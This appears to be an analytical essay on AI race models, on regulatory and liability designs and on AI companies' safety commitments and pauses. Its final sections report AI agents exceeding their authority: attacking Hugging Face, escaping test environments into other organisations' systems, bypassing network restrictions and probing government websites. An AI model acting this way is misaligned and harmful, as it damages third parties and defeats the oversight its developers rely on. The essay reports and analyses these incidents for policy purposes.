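Exempting refusers from penalties can make developers safer because punishing committers race rather than stay Safe when they face a refuser. The refuser can then no longer take the whole prize from a careful rival.

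A refuser earns *s*(1 − *r*) against either another refuser or a punishing committer. Two punishing committers earn 1 each, minus the small cost of arranging the agreement. Ignoring that cost, committing earns more than refusing when 1 is more than *s*(1 − *r*), which is the same condition under which two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones. At a risk of 20 per cent developers refuse and go fast, and at 50 per cent they commit and slow down, without a regulator having to work out which they should do.

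Stopping developers that commit and then cheat requires a penalty. Without one, a cheat earns 2*s*(1 − *r*) against a developer that keeps its word, just as an Unsafe developer did in the original race, and the dilemma returns. A weak penalty only partly solves the problem. If punishment slows each side by one step per round, a cheat still wins the race, though slowly, and copying favours cheats over punishers up to a risk of about 60 per cent. Joining is voluntary but the commitment is binding, so the result does not support pledges that companies can break without penalty.

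An outside institution can impose the penalties instead, so competitors don't have to slow themselves down to punish each other. Han and colleagues find similar results here, with commitments reducing Unsafe play in the dilemma zone without affecting low-risk races. Commitments are less effective in the dilemma zone when the institutional penalty is smaller. The next table compares the approaches when penalties are strong and put little burden on the punisher, and Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast.

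| Private risk | Better for both | No penalties | Penalties for all Unsafe play | Penalties only for broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Often Safe, which is over-regulation | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Mostly Safe | Mostly Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The proposal combines both kinds of policy by using a penalty to enforce an agreement that makes each developer's caution depend on its rival's. It works less well as a model for an industry with several leading companies. The paper studies agreements between two developers and leaves larger agreements to future work. If five companies were racing for one prize and one refused to join an agreement, the other four would have to choose between racing as well and letting that company win.

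### A few influential developers

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place up to 1,024 developers in networks where each one races against its neighbours and copies them. Arranging them in a grid with four or eight neighbours each makes almost no difference. But when a few developers have many connections and most have few, Unsafe play falls and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear.

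Well-connected developers matter because others copy them. At a risk of 50 per cent, making the best-connected developers permanently Safe sharply reduces Unsafe play among the rest. At 10 per cent, where being Unsafe is better for everyone, the same change reduces it much more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator unsure of the risk could concentrate on a few influential developers. The approach is riskier when the prize is distant, because making only the best-connected developer permanently Safe is then usually enough to make all the others Safe, even where this leaves them worse off.

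Part of the effect comes from assuming that a developer in more races earns more in total. When the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the results look much like those for the grid. There are also only a few leading AI companies, and they mostly compete with all the others, so they resemble the original model more than a network with a few hubs. A leading company's rivals may also not simply copy it. In Gan's model, where each company calculates its best response, when one developer slows down alone, the other two slow down only a little.

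### When a weak rule backfires

A penalty can also fail because it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. Each decides how much to spend on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both and strictly penalises any company that falls short.

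A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a rule can reduce safety. Suppose each unit of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the companies split equally, and *x* units of safety work cost a company *x*²/100, in millions of dollars. Without a rule, each company does 25 units of work, so the product's safety is 50. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 45. The generalist can stop its safety work, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 45 alone. The generalist saves $6.25 million and loses only $2.5 million in revenue, but the product's safety falls from 50 to 45.

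| Rule | Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Generalist's gain ($ million) | Specialist's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Finished product must reach 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5 | 2.25 |
| General model must reach 35 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 17.75 | 23.75 |
| General model must reach 35 and finished product 70 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 22.75 | 22.75 |

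A very weak rule does no damage here, because if the product only had to reach 30, the generalist would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save. A requirement of 55 on the specialist alone would raise safety, but the specialist would have to do all the work and would lose money on it. If the requirement were so high that the rest of the business couldn't cover the loss, the specialist would abandon the product.

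In general, the paper finds that a rule backfires only when the level it requires is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation. This can happen when the rule covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers only the generalist. The paper proves that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs rise with the square of effort and the companies would put some effort into both safety and performance without regulation. This holds whether better performance lowers the cost of safety, leaves it unchanged, or raises it slightly.

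The last row of the table shows that strong enough rules on both companies can raise both safety and profits. The finding that rules on generalists alone don't backfire supports the decision by Illinois and New York to target generalists, but their laws set no minimum level of safety.

In the model, the specialist can only add to the safety of what it receives. But adapting a real AI system can remove safeguards that its developer built in, which is a reason to regulate specialists as well. The model also has no competing generalists, so it leaves open whether racing against others would lead the generalist to do even less safety work.

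### How much depends on the assumptions

The models of Han and colleagues count a penalty as over-regulation if the developers would have earned more without it. That is a reasonable test only if nobody else gets hurt. Suppose a disaster also costs the public *h* times the value of the prize. Two Unsafe developers then do more good than two Safe ones only when the risk is below

(1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

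With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 33 per cent if the public loses nothing. It falls to 17 per cent if the public loses as much as the prize is worth, and to about 3 per cent if it loses nine times as much. The developers don't bear this harm, so they behave as before. With the largest loss, the dilemma zone runs from 3 to 78 per cent, and most of what counts as over-regulation in the models becomes justified.

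The public may also benefit from getting the technology sooner, which has the opposite effect. If success is worth as much to the public as to the developers, and the harm to the public from a disaster is still nine times the prize, the threshold is about 6 per cent. The case for over-regulation therefore depends on how public benefits compare with public harms, neither of which the models include.

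Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster also harms the Safe rival, and find that the thresholds for a large, close prize don't change. But the Safe rival has already lost the race by then, so it has only its small market income left to lose. The more recent *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. That may be true of some accidents, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

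Leaving refusers unpunished has the same problem. In the commitment model, a developer that openly refuses to be Safe risks only its own earnings, so not punishing it does no harm when the risk is low. If it can also injure the public, that is a reason to restrain it by law, whether or not it has promised anything.

The models also give speed great weight. Payoffs are measured as earnings per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts as one and a half times as valuable. This makes sense if the winner can immediately start another race for an equally large prize. If there is only one prize and it is worth the same whenever it arrives, two Unsafe developers do worse than two Safe ones at any risk above zero. At the discount rate in Gan's model, finishing in 18 months instead of 27 makes the prize only about 2 per cent more valuable, so a risk above about 2 per cent would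 outweigh the gain.

Suppose the loser gets a quarter of the prize and keeps it even if the winner has a setback. The upper threshold then falls from 78 to 53 per cent, so developers become careful at much lower levels of risk without any penalty. This supports the case for reducing competitive pressure, although it doesn't help when the risk is below 53 per cent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that existing models mainly cover races with a single winner, whereas several AI systems may coexist and serve different markets. They add that the models leave out the effect of users' trust on developers, which could make carelessness less rewarding.

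Voluntary commitments leave developers, rather than the regulator, to estimate the risk. A company that believes the risk is 20 per cent when it is actually 50 per cent will refuse to commit and race ahead. In the models, developers correct such mistakes by watching many races and copying whoever did well. That could work for frequent, limited accidents, but not for a catastrophe that happens once and affects everyone. A regulator would therefore need evidence about the risk from tests and audits before deciding to leave companies alone when they refuse to commit.

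## Whether rivals can hold back without an enforcer

In the models of Han and colleagues, developers keep their commitments only if someone punishes those that break them. But a company might also keep its word because breaking it would start a race that endangers its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, find that this motive can keep two firms to a safe pace without an outside enforcer if the danger is great enough and each firm can see quickly enough what the other is doing.

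### A race with no finishing line

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of all its development so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed *g*, less than one.

A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard until safety catches up.

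Neither firm can win outright. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*).

A firm's own development increases its profit at the rate α, and its rival's development reduces that profit at the lower rate β. Firms discount later profits at the rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of play. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold reaches them. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up with the leader, which meanwhile does whatever is best for itself.

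### Comparing a joint race with joint restraint

As an invented example, suppose a unit of time is a year, α is 0.5, β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 20 per cent a year, because its own progress adds 50 percentage points and its rival's takes away 30. When both pace, they develop at half speed and each firm's profit grows at 10 per cent a year.

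Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)] = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

years of current profit. If both race forever, they are worth

1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ] = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect later profits. Racing is worth 6.7 years of profit at a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 years at 0.2. Joint pacing is better than joint racing when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.1 here.

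The hazard might rise as capabilities move further ahead of safety. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold as valuable as one with the rising hazard. For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.05 each year of racing, the effective hazard is about 0.15.

### What each firm would do

The break-even point of 0.1 compares only two outcomes the firms might reach together, but each firm's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety research, each gives up 10 points of profit growth. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 25 points, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. In return, a leader on the threshold avoids the hazard. If the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, slowing is therefore worthwhile only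 if the rival slows too, while above 0.25 it is worthwhile for a leader even alone.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same cut-offs for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
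| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, an agreement to keep pacing would fail without an enforcer. A firm that always races is never behind, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself 6.7 years of profit by racing, and neither will accept the 5 years it would earn under the agreement. The firms wouldn't want the agreement to succeed either, because it would benefit only outsiders, whose losses the model leaves out.

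At a hazard of 0.2, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can ensure that both pace just by slowing down itself. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm that is slightly ahead and paces until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. An agreement can lead both firms to pace by changing what each expects the other to do. Once both expect pacing, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

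Firms keep such an agreement because breaking it would start a race. In the simplest version, both firms pace until one departs from the agreement, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing from a tie if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium, but racing forever would be a terrible response to a false alarm. At a hazard of 0.2, a disaster would occur after five years of racing on average. The pacing profile is more forgiving, because a firm that falls behind races only until it has caught up, and both can then wait for safety again.

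In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would do worse by promising to pace itself whatever its rival did than by making a conditional promise. At a hazard of 0.2, the rival could respond to the unconditional promise by racing and expect 6.7 years of profit instead of 5. This conflicts with the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to the University of Chicago account, competitors in that model should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the percentage gain from a firm's own progress is the same when its rival is slower, so one firm's restraint gives the other no reason to slow down.

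*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts an exchange between two AI executives, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant what they said, they believe the danger is great enough to make a joint pause worthwhile, and an agreement might not need an outside enforcer. But a company that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others are ready to stop.

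Even an agreement that sustains itself may not be the one the public would choose. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes both earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. This form of cooperation requires both firms to accept some risk of disaster. With the numbers used here, it is possible at hazards from 0.1 up to 0.2.

### When the danger is very high

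Above a hazard of 0.25, an agreement should hardly be necessary, since a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. This conclusion is weaker when the firms are exactly level, because a firm that slows alone doesn't reduce the danger when its rival carries on past the threshold. In a version of the model with hidden development, Fudenberg and Koh find that a joint race can still be an equilibrium at any hazard, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium that doesn't require every threat to be credible. An agreement might therefore still help both firms slow down at the same time.

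In other models, great danger may not restrain rivals at all. *Racing to Ruin* considers a danger that stays at the level it has reached even after every firm has stopped. A firm then bears that danger whether or not it stops, and by stopping it can avoid only a further increase. If the danger is higher by the same amount at every stage, the firms race for longer because they have less future profit to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which coming first brings a large advantage and a catastrophe hurts everyone. The players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be.

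The difference is what a firm achieves by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can remove the danger by holding back until safety catches up. If a rival would deploy the same system a month later, or if existing systems would stay dangerous, holding back removes little of the danger and the firm gives up just as much. Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that companies will restrain themselves, because they must also believe that stopping would make them safer.

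### Starting early and letting a rival catch up

Restraint also has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 0.2. If they pause, their profits stop growing while the danger continues. With the numbers above, pausing is worthwhile only if safety research would catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, the firms keep racing even under the pacing profile, although disaster is then eventually certain. At a hazard of 0.15, the limit is about a year.

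The leader also has to give up its lead. Under the pacing profile, a leader on the threshold keeps to the speed of safety research while its rival develops at full speed and catches up. At a hazard of 0.2, the leader accepts this only if its lead amounts to less than about 2.1 years of full-speed development, and with a larger lead it would rather race. The rival also has a reason to hurry, since the leader would be less willing to wait for a slow rival.

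Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would let companies keep their commercial positions. That may make an agreement easier for the leader to sign, but in this equilibrium the follower joins because doing so lets it catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a different bargain, in which the follower stays out of one kind of technology in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries. This can reduce the risk without an enforcer, but when technological dominance is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

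### What makes restraint easier

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by matching its speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cut-off falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.125. At a hazard of 0.08, two firms that could only race before can now sustain an agreement. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

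A higher hazard also favours pacing in the model. Patience does too if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later years. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cut-offs, so the unusually high discount rate in the example doesn't affect them.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. They say that if firms also bore any of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer conditions under which both firms always race. Liability for those losses could have this effect.

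At a hazard of 0.05, the firms in the example would race. Suppose a law makes each firm pay five times its current annual profit if a disaster happens. The expected cost is 0.05 × 5, or 25 per cent of profit a year. That reduces the value of racing from 6.7 years of profit to 5, the same as pacing. With any larger payment, both firms prefer pacing and an agreement can sustain itself. But racing remains an equilibrium until the expected cost reaches about 57 per cent of profit, which requires a payment of more than 11 years' profit. Above that level, a leader on the threshold would slow down even if its rival raced.

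Moderate liability may therefore work by making an agreement possible. A company facing moderate liability would still race if it expected its rivals to, so people who favour regulating each developer have a reason to support coordination as well, unless they can make the penalties very large.

Since a company could not pay after such a disaster, the government would have to collect the expected cost in advance. For example, it could require insurance whose premium depends on how far a company's systems have outpaced safety research. Someone would then have to estimate the hazard and decide where the threshold is. Both firms in the model know the hazard and the threshold exactly, but real companies disagree about them.

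Two other assumptions make cooperation look easier than it is. The model has only two firms, so each has just one rival to watch. It also has safety research advancing at the same rate whatever the firms do. But the leading companies do much of that research themselves, so a pause would help more if they moved staff to safety work and less if they cut safety funding along with everything else.

### Hidden development

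So far, each firm has known exactly how capable its rival is. Companies usually know about each other's released models, but a rival may be using more powerful ones internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which development stays hidden until a model is deployed, after a fixed lag *L*. Profits and danger also begin only at deployment.

A firm that breaks the agreement can now race in secret for *L* years before its rival responds. This gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps in the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.2, breaking the agreement is worth 3.3 years of profit if the rival notices immediately and 4.2 if the rival takes two years to notice. At a lag of 4.6 years, it is worth 5 years of profit, the same as pacing. The next table shows the longest lag at which the agreement survives, calculated from the model with the same numbers as before.

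| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.2 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. A delay of a few months between finishing a model and releasing it could ruin an agreement at a hazard of 0.11, but would make little difference at 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten this delay.

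The model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that an AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. A company that uses a powerful system internally can cause a disaster before its rivals know the system exists. It may also use the system to speed up its own research, which would make a secret lead grow faster.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that rivals would be safer if they knew less about each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. As in the version described earlier, enmity, *e*, measures how much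 a team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and *e* is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a level above its lead, the weaker team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The table compares two possible races.

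| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes much more dangerous and an uneven one becomes safe. The first effect is larger in this example, so the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, rises from 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when both are public. The chance is zero if neither team knows even its own capability. A team then doesn't know whether it needs to cut corners to win, and if it starts from full safety, the extra risk from cutting them only just balances the extra chance of winning.

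Ignorance of capabilities reduces the risk less when more teams compete. With five teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if nobody knows any capability, and about 67 per cent if each team knows only its own or if all capabilities are public. The ranking of these cases can also change if the teams care less about losing. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

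Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, and to keep it private otherwise. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. This exception is important because the teams in their model never try to reach an agreement.

### How much a small lead matters

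In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a tiny amount. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states competing to build a dangerous military technology and let luck play a part. If a state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / [1 + exp(−*md*)].

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

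When *m* is low, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so even closely matched rivals stay careful. Knowing that they are close therefore does little harm, and knowing that they are far apart still helps. When *m* is high, closely matched rivals cut safety drastically. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Rivals that don't know their own capabilities are never worse off than rivals that know only their own.

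Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when developers have a clear idea of how effort turns into success, for example because they are improving an existing technology. This probably describes AI companies that expect more computing power to produce a better model. It fits less well if the next advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, as it can among AI companies, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own caution.

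The paper uses historical races to illustrate these effects. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union was making, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviet Union had really had the missiles and proved it, because they would have known they couldn't catch up.

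The rest of the story supports their argument less well, because the United States kept building missiles after learning that it was ten times ahead, and had over 1,000 by 1965. The atomic bomb is a better example of a race that good information might have slowed. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. But these are a few selected cases in which many other things also changed, so they show only that the effects are plausible.

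### Capability and conduct

The models lead to different conclusions about information partly because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. ask what happens when rivals learn how capable the others are. Each side then chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the important information is that a rival has sped up, and a firm can respond to it. An agreement can survive because each firm knows that the other would find out about a breach.

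The models also differ on close races, which are the most dangerous kind when there is one prize and a tiny lead wins it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, so a tiny lead is worth only slightly more than none, and the firms' agreement works best when they are level. If the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead, the race would be more like the one-prize models, and learning that a rival was close behind could be dangerous even with an agreement in place.

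Delays in learning what a rival has done can also make it harder to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again. In the basic model, its rival sees the stop immediately. In an extended version, the rival learns of it only after a random delay, and each firm also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can avoid disaster by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows.

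When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, it is safer to stop first, because the other firm will follow sooner. But faster news also weakens an agreement to stop together, because each firm is tempted to keep going a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, and if both do that, neither stops.

In the paper's example, the hazard of disaster is 1 a year, so a race would last a year on average. If a firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping together can work when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, and stopping first is worthwhile when news takes less than about seven months. Between those delays, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. Cutting the monitoring delay from three years to one would therefore rule out the only agreement the firms could have made.

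This problem occurs only when trust is very low. In the same example, it disappears once a firm thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that its rival would stop. The threshold is this low because the race is so dangerous that firms will take almost any chance to end it. A less dangerous race would require more trust. Firms could also reduce the temptation to wait by having an outsider halt their training runs at the same time, so that neither has to go first.

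### What to share

When companies agree to a limit, the most useful information they can share is whether each is keeping to it, and they should share it quickly. Anthropic's conditions for a pause, which Lawfare quotes, include a way for each lab to verify that the others have stopped, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Those rules matter because a company that wrongly suspects a rival of cheating may start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

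Sharing safety methods also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model if it speeds up safety research. The effect of sharing evidence about the hazard is less predictable. Such evidence would encourage restraint in a company that had underestimated the danger, but a company that had overestimated it might start to race. Withholding reassuring evidence to prevent this would be hard to justify and would probably damage trust if others found out.

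Exact comparisons between unreleased models are the riskiest thing to publish, particularly if no agreement is in force and the leaders are close. An evaluator could instead report only whether each company is below an agreed limit. This would reveal a breach without showing a careful company how close its rival is to overtaking it. But two companies that both reach the limit would know they are level, and each would then rely on the evaluator to notice if the other exceeded it.

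## What joint commitments by AI companies have achieved

In the models, rivals keep a joint promise only if they can check on each other or someone punishes whoever breaks it. AI companies have been making joint promises since 2023, mostly without either safeguard. They have often kept, at least in part, their promises to publish documents and allow outside testing, but they have not agreed to a common limit on how fast they develop AI.

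### Early promises

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety and shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and worrying new capabilities. They share this information in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge how much they share or whether sharing it has prevented any harm.

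More is public about two exercises outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings that August. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Close rivals can therefore share sensitive information with the same outsider while competing to develop AI, though neither exercise required any company to slow its development.

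AI companies promised more in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A company that kept this promise might have to stop while its rivals carried on.

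Most signatories published some form of safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its policy six months later. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their policies. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report on the model. Google replied that it had kept the commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

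Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but for a different set of promises, which companies began making in 2023. The 16 companies earned an average of just over half of the available points overall, but only 17 per cent of those for protecting their models from theft. The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its models well but kept its security arrangements secret could score badly.

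### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had also made an individual commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

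Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, including that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Instead of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

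Companies rarely give up a safety commitment and openly name competition as a reason. The new condition also fits that explanation, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its rivals are close, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

Fudenberg and Koh found that a conditional promise works better than an unconditional one, which is a partial defence of the change. But a condition about the size of Anthropic's lead gives a rival no reason to slow down, because the rival could not bring about a pause by being more careful.

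The change may have other explanations. The pledge cost Anthropic little in 2023, when its models were much less capable. By 2026, a pause would have cost it a great deal of revenue even without competitors. A company in that position has an obvious reason to blame its rivals. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for companies without a lead. Supporters of regulating each developer can point out that a company cannot rewrite a legal duty that becomes expensive.

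### Pauses without an agreement

About six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work without a binding agreement with rivals. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. In response, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

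Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models had also reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

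OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On the 20th, an agent it was training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

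These decisions count against the simple claim that no company will slow down alone. They are easier to explain if developers become careful when they expect to be penalized for carelessness. OpenAI had good reason to expect legal trouble, since its agents had broken into another company. California sued it in November, too late to have caused the pauses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

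OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to stop. Customers would hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its authority, and a developer learns less from a training run if the model is evading its restrictions. A company with no competitors might have paused for the same reasons.

The pauses with a known length were also short. Under Gan's assumptions, a developer that waited alone for two weeks would lose just over 1 per cent of its expected payoff, before counting any gain in safety, while one that waited a year would lose about 27 per cent. A company could easily accept the first loss and refuse the second, so OpenAI's pauses are compatible with Anthropic's new policy. Each company was willing to stop briefly to fix a danger that its own systems had already revealed, but Anthropic would not promise a halt that might make it fall behind its competitors.

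A more informative case would be one of two closely matched companies stopping for a long time because of a risk that fell mainly on the public. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. The timing was bad for OpenAI, since Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news came out. But the fault in OpenAI's model also threatened its paying customers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

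Amodei's September call for pacing quickly produced one promise that outsiders could check. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing that access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

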